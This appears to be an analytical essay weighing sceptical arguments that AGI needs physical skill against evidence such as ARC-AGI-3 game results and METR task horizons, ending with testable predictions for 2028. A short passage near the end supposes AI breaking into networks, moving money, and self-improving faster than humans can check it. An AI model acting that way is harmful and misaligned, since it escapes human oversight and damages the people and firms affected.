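In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of how efficiently AI learns, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Taken literally, that includes folding shirts and driving through roadworks. A robot that needed thousands of demonstrations to learn what a person picks up in an afternoon would not meet this definition, even if it eventually mastered the task.

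OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whether that includes physical work depends on how one measures "most". Suppose an economy has 40 office workers earning $90,000 each and 60 manual workers earning $45,000 each. Office work accounts for 57% of the pay but 40% of the jobs, so an AI that did all of it and nothing else would be AGI if measured by pay but not if measured by jobs. OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" could therefore be accurate by the company's own definition even if no robot can reliably load a dishwasher.

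*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, including visual and auditory processing, at 10 points each. It leaves out motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 in 2025, with 4 points for vision and none for storing long-term memories. A perfect vision score would have raised its total only to 63, so perception was not its main weakness.

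Hendrycks and colleagues chose to leave bodily abilities out of their list. They took the list from a psychological theory of human abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) gives a fuller version with 16 broad abilities, including tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor ones.

| Definition | Does a misread picture count against AGI? | Does a clumsy robot? |
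|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Yes, if it makes a skill slower to learn | Yes |
| OpenAI | Only if it costs the system work | Only if "most" work includes manual jobs |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | No |

A definition of general intelligence that ignores the body can still be hard to meet. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this one requires parity in every ability, so none of the systems researchers scored in 2024 and 2025 meets it.

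People who are paralysed are as intelligent as anyone else, which is a good reason to separate intelligence from physical skill. A reader of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's blog raised the similar case of a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Both points are sound, so the premise that general intelligence requires physical skill is plausible for claims that AI will replace human labour, but weak for claims about intelligence itself.

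A more defensible premise for sceptics is that general intelligence requires understanding the physical world, with or without a body to act in it. Someone who can't lift a chair still knows what will happen if you pull it out from under a person who is about to sit down.

### Predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks current systems lack this understanding. In an April lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He says almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions.

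LeCun's remedy is a world model, a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

A robot can compare whole plans before it moves by feeding each predicted state back into its model to predict the next one. With four possible actions at each step, there are over a million ten-step plans (4¹⁰), so a practical planner examines only the promising ones.

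Learning *f* from video is difficult because many details are unpredictable. LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand: the pen will fall, but nobody can predict in which direction. If its tip is equally likely to land 14 centimetres to the left or right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the midpoint, where the tip never lands. A network that predicts every pixel this way produces a blurry image.

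The design LeCun favours, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts a description of the scene instead of the pixels. One network converts each observation into a list of numbers, *z*, and another learns to predict the next list by reducing the error

*L* = ‖*P*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *z*ₜ₊₁‖².

The description can record that the pen has fallen and omit the direction in which it fell. Training must also keep the network from giving every scene the same description, which would reduce the error to zero without teaching the network anything.

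Many action loops fit LeCun's diagnosis, since an agent that reliably predicted that a wall would still be there would not keep walking into it. But in *AI for the Real World*, an interview about his company AMI Labs, he goes further and says that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting consequences and will never manage everyday planning. He makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as saying that language models are essentially useless with real signals such as video. That claim is too strong, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 humanoid episodes using a head camera, though this is still far below human performance.

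LeCun has a financial interest in the question, since AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models, but his timetable is still cautious. He told the audience at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it.

### Robots that cannot feel

Brooks, who founded several robot companies, including one that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, makes a narrower case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He argues that companies are training humanoid robots on the wrong data. Figure and Tesla were relying on videos of people doing chores, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press or whether an object is starting to slip.

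A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches and took about four times as long, although she could see as well as before and could still feel forces in her muscles.

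Brooks also answers the objection that large networks have learned speech, vision and language from raw data, arguing that those successes depended on decades of engineering. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs, and designers of vision networks borrowed from what biologists knew about the visual cortex. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back. But a robot might not need human-like touch. One reader suggested that infrared, ultrasound or other sensors could replace it, and Brooks replied that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. Better sensors might close the gap he describes without any advance in intelligence.

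Brooks also argues that a successful demonstration is a long way from a product. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he points out that Waymo's cars, which look fully driverless, rely on customer agents and gig workers who shut doors left open by passengers, in addition to the remote assistants. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, he calls the rate of human intervention the key measure of progress in driverless cars.

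Brooks expects no dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030, and no robot product that can get around almost any American home by then. He now thinks the date for home navigation may be too early, because he has seen no laboratory demonstration among real clutter, steps and narrow gaps between furniture. Figure's trial in 30 unfamiliar homes partly addresses this concern, but its robots completed only 56% of their tasks.

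Brooks has published and reviewed his forecasts since 2018, which is more than most commentators do. But a forecast of "no earlier than 2030" is wrong only if the event happens before 2030. If a home robot arrives in 2060, the forecast would still be correct. His record is therefore better evidence that enthusiasts are too optimistic than that his own dates are accurate.

### How much data the senses carry

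A third sceptical argument is that language carries too little information. LeCun's version compares a child with a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second, so the total is

2 × 10⁶ × 5.8 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which LeCun says would take a person 400,000 years to read. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

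But the two totals are about equal, so the comparison shows at most that language models have seen the wrong kind of data, not too little of it. Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn, since one second of looking at a wall is much like the next. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still grow up with ordinary intelligence, though they learn from touch, hearing and movement. The leading models of 2026 train on pictures as well as text.

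*Some thoughts pointing to slower AI take-off*, a forum post from when ChatGPT was new, predicts slower progress partly because of the amount of data that perception involves. A written description of a scene takes up a few kilobytes and a video takes up megabytes, so an AI that operates in the physical world would need input and output several orders of magnitude larger than a text-based one, and more computing power. The post also notes that a program can play several games of Go in a second, while practice with real people happens in real time.

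One reply to the post is that software can reduce a scene to a compact list of objects, giving each one's position, rotation and the places where a robot could grip it. Uncompressed colour video of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at 30 frames a second takes about 94 million bytes a second. A list of 50 objects at 40 bytes each, updated ten times a second, takes 20,000 bytes a second, almost 5,000 times less.

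Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, tested this idea on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent plays without instructions on a grid of coloured squares. He marked several kinds of description against a 28-point answer key that he had written in advance. A full listing of the squares and shapes scored 3 points. A short briefing scored 25, using about 370 tokens instead of 3,500. It contained computed facts, such as which areas connect, and guesses about what each object does.

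In 23 other games, the facts that Banwait's system computed about shapes and positions were always right, but its guesses about an object's role, made from a single frame, were right only 6% to 50% of the time. A compact description can give a block's position, but an agent may have to push the block to learn that it opens a door. The system therefore labels each role as a guess and suggests one action that would test it. This guards against the false notes that kept AI Pokémon players stuck.

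These games also give the software the exact colour of every square. In a kitchen, a system must first pick the mug out of an image, and models miscount and misplace objects at this step. Someone must also decide in advance which facts about the kitchen to list, and a list of positions and grips leaves out that a plate is wet.

### Learning games that nobody has explained

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is also the best evidence against the sceptics. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours, in which the agent can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a square. It has to work out for itself what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar objects, and the ones used for official scores are unpublished, so an agent can't rely on walkthroughs as it can in Pokémon.

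The score rewards finishing levels in fewer actions. If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more.

In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories.

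| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Better memory helped much more than extra reasoning did, and it was cheaper. The best run with better memory cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in this set, compared with $26,098 for extra reasoning. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt.

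With the memory features and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who finished the level, which makes the comparison harder for the model. But testers earned a bonus for finishing games, not for saving moves, and people can often try a key faster than they can think about it. The claim that humans can solve every game is also weaker than it may seem, because ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished.

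In a separate test where Astra could write code, it built programs that modelled each game. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one to find routes, one for combat, one for the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Those programs are a world model in LeCun's sense, and they contradict the claim that these models can't predict the consequences of their actions. He could still fairly defend his views on robots by replying that a grid of coloured squares is close to the symbolic domains where he already expects language models to do well.

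Researchers disagree about how much of the earlier difficulty was perceptual. *ARC-AGI-3* rules out perception as the limit because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers gave it a harness designed with similar games in mind. Banwait reaches the opposite conclusion. On one game level, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after more than 200 actions when it received the grid as numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 when it received a picture. That was a single trial. On a harder level, the model succeeded after he explained the objects and the rules, which is more than help with perception. The Opus harness also supplied strategy, so neither result isolates perception.

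ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It cautions that its games have a narrow format, with fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The designers wanted to test reasoning rather than perception, so the games change only when the model acts. Each frame contains only 2,048 bytes, about 1/1,500 of an uncompressed camera image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Astra's result therefore refutes the claim that current systems can't learn an unfamiliar world by acting in it, but only for worlds that are easy to perceive and don't change between the model's actions.

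### Longer tasks at a computer

Another argument for near-term AGI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of work for a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours. Two more years at that rate would multiply it by about 100, to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

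The result is sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over two years, the first figure implies 104-fold growth and the second almost 300-fold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take them 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily after that. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

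Forecasts based on the trend have held up fairly well. In January, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered this much too low because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure is close to her original forecast, though METR obtained it with new, harder tasks.

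A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Most are software tasks with answers that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

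If that ratio stayed constant at 33, it would only mean a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. But Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, AI is improving more slowly at messy work, and the trend is a less reliable guide to when AI will be able to do it. None of these figures measures skill in the physical world.

### Whether AI research could speed up robotics

AI could still close the physical gap indirectly, by doing the research needed to close it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup comes from AI's own contribution to research. The estimate ranges from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz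 (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report to mean that in less than a year, AI may be able to improve itself without human researchers.

Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because the computing power needed for experiments could limit it. Forethought, a research group, argues that shortages of good data would also slow such progress but not stop it.

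Robotics has further limits. AI can write simulators, design rewards and improve training methods, and better methods have already helped robot arms recover from unusual starting positions. But somebody still has to build the hands, wear them out, measure what they feel and test them near people. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, the whole programme becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

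times faster. Suppose a programme would take ten years. If AI speeds up half of the work tenfold, the programme takes 5.5 years, and even infinitely fast research could not bring it below five. If AI speeds up 95% of the work tenfold, it takes less than 18 months. Nobody has measured *f* for robotics. Good simulation would raise it, while Brooks's argument about touch implies that much of the work must happen on real hardware.

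The premise that the gap will not close soon is therefore the least certain of the three. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected the number of actions to remain a dividing line between people and AI, but Astra crossed that line within the year. Progress on physical tasks may be slower, because a system can replay a game on a screen thousands of times in an afternoon, while a robot hand cannot practice that quickly.

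### Large effects before reliable robots

Even if robots remain clumsy, AI could transform much of the work people do at computers. One reason is that a failed attempt there often does little harm and can be repeated. If a coding agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts and an automatic test catches every failure, five independent attempts give it a 99% chance of success (1 − 0.4⁵). A robot that carries a vase up the stairs gets only one attempt. Software also spreads faster than robots. A company can give a new model to all its customers in a day, but a factory that makes 10,000 robots a month needs more than eight years to make a million.

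Many serious risks don't require a body either. An AI with access to computers could break into networks, move money, or instruct people to do physical work. If AI does speed up AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers, the models could also change faster than anybody can check them.

Poor understanding of the world does not make these systems safe. LeCun himself says that it might be dangerous to let a system act when it can't predict the consequences. An agent that trusts a false note for 1,800 turns wastes time in a video game, but it could do real damage if it managed a company's accounts. So even for someone who accepts every sceptical premise, these failures are weak grounds for expecting little change or little danger in the next few years.

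### What each side should expect by the end of 2028

The two sides can argue for years without addressing each other's claims unless they make predictions that differ. The table lists some that follow from their arguments.

| What to watch | If the sceptics are right | If AGI that includes physical work is near |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in homes | No product copes with ordinary clutter and stairs | Robots do many chores in unfamiliar homes without remote help |
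| Robot hands | Hands trained mainly on video still fail at work that people do by feel | They can light a match or find keys in a bag |
| Driverless taxis | Human interventions stop becoming rarer as the service spreads | Interventions keep falling, even around roadworks and in new cities |
| Work at a computer | Real projects lag further behind METR's tasks | Horizons reach thousands of hours, and real projects catch up |
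| Design of AI systems | Purpose-built world models overtake agents based on language models | General-purpose models keep improving without a new design |

Someone who uses Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI can expect it soon and still predict no progress with robotic hands or home robots. The sceptics don't have to agree with each other. If AMI Labs' world models worked well by 2028, LeCun would be right about what AI systems were missing, but the gap would close sooner than Brooks expects.

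Some outcomes would be more informative than others. Suppose a sceptic gives reliable home robots a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and an optimist gives them 50%. If the robots arrive, the odds shift tenfold towards the optimist (0.50/0.05). If they don't, the odds shift less than twofold towards the sceptic (0.95/0.50), because the optimist also gave that outcome a 50% chance. Further gains in mathematics and coding would barely shift the odds, since LeCun expects them too.
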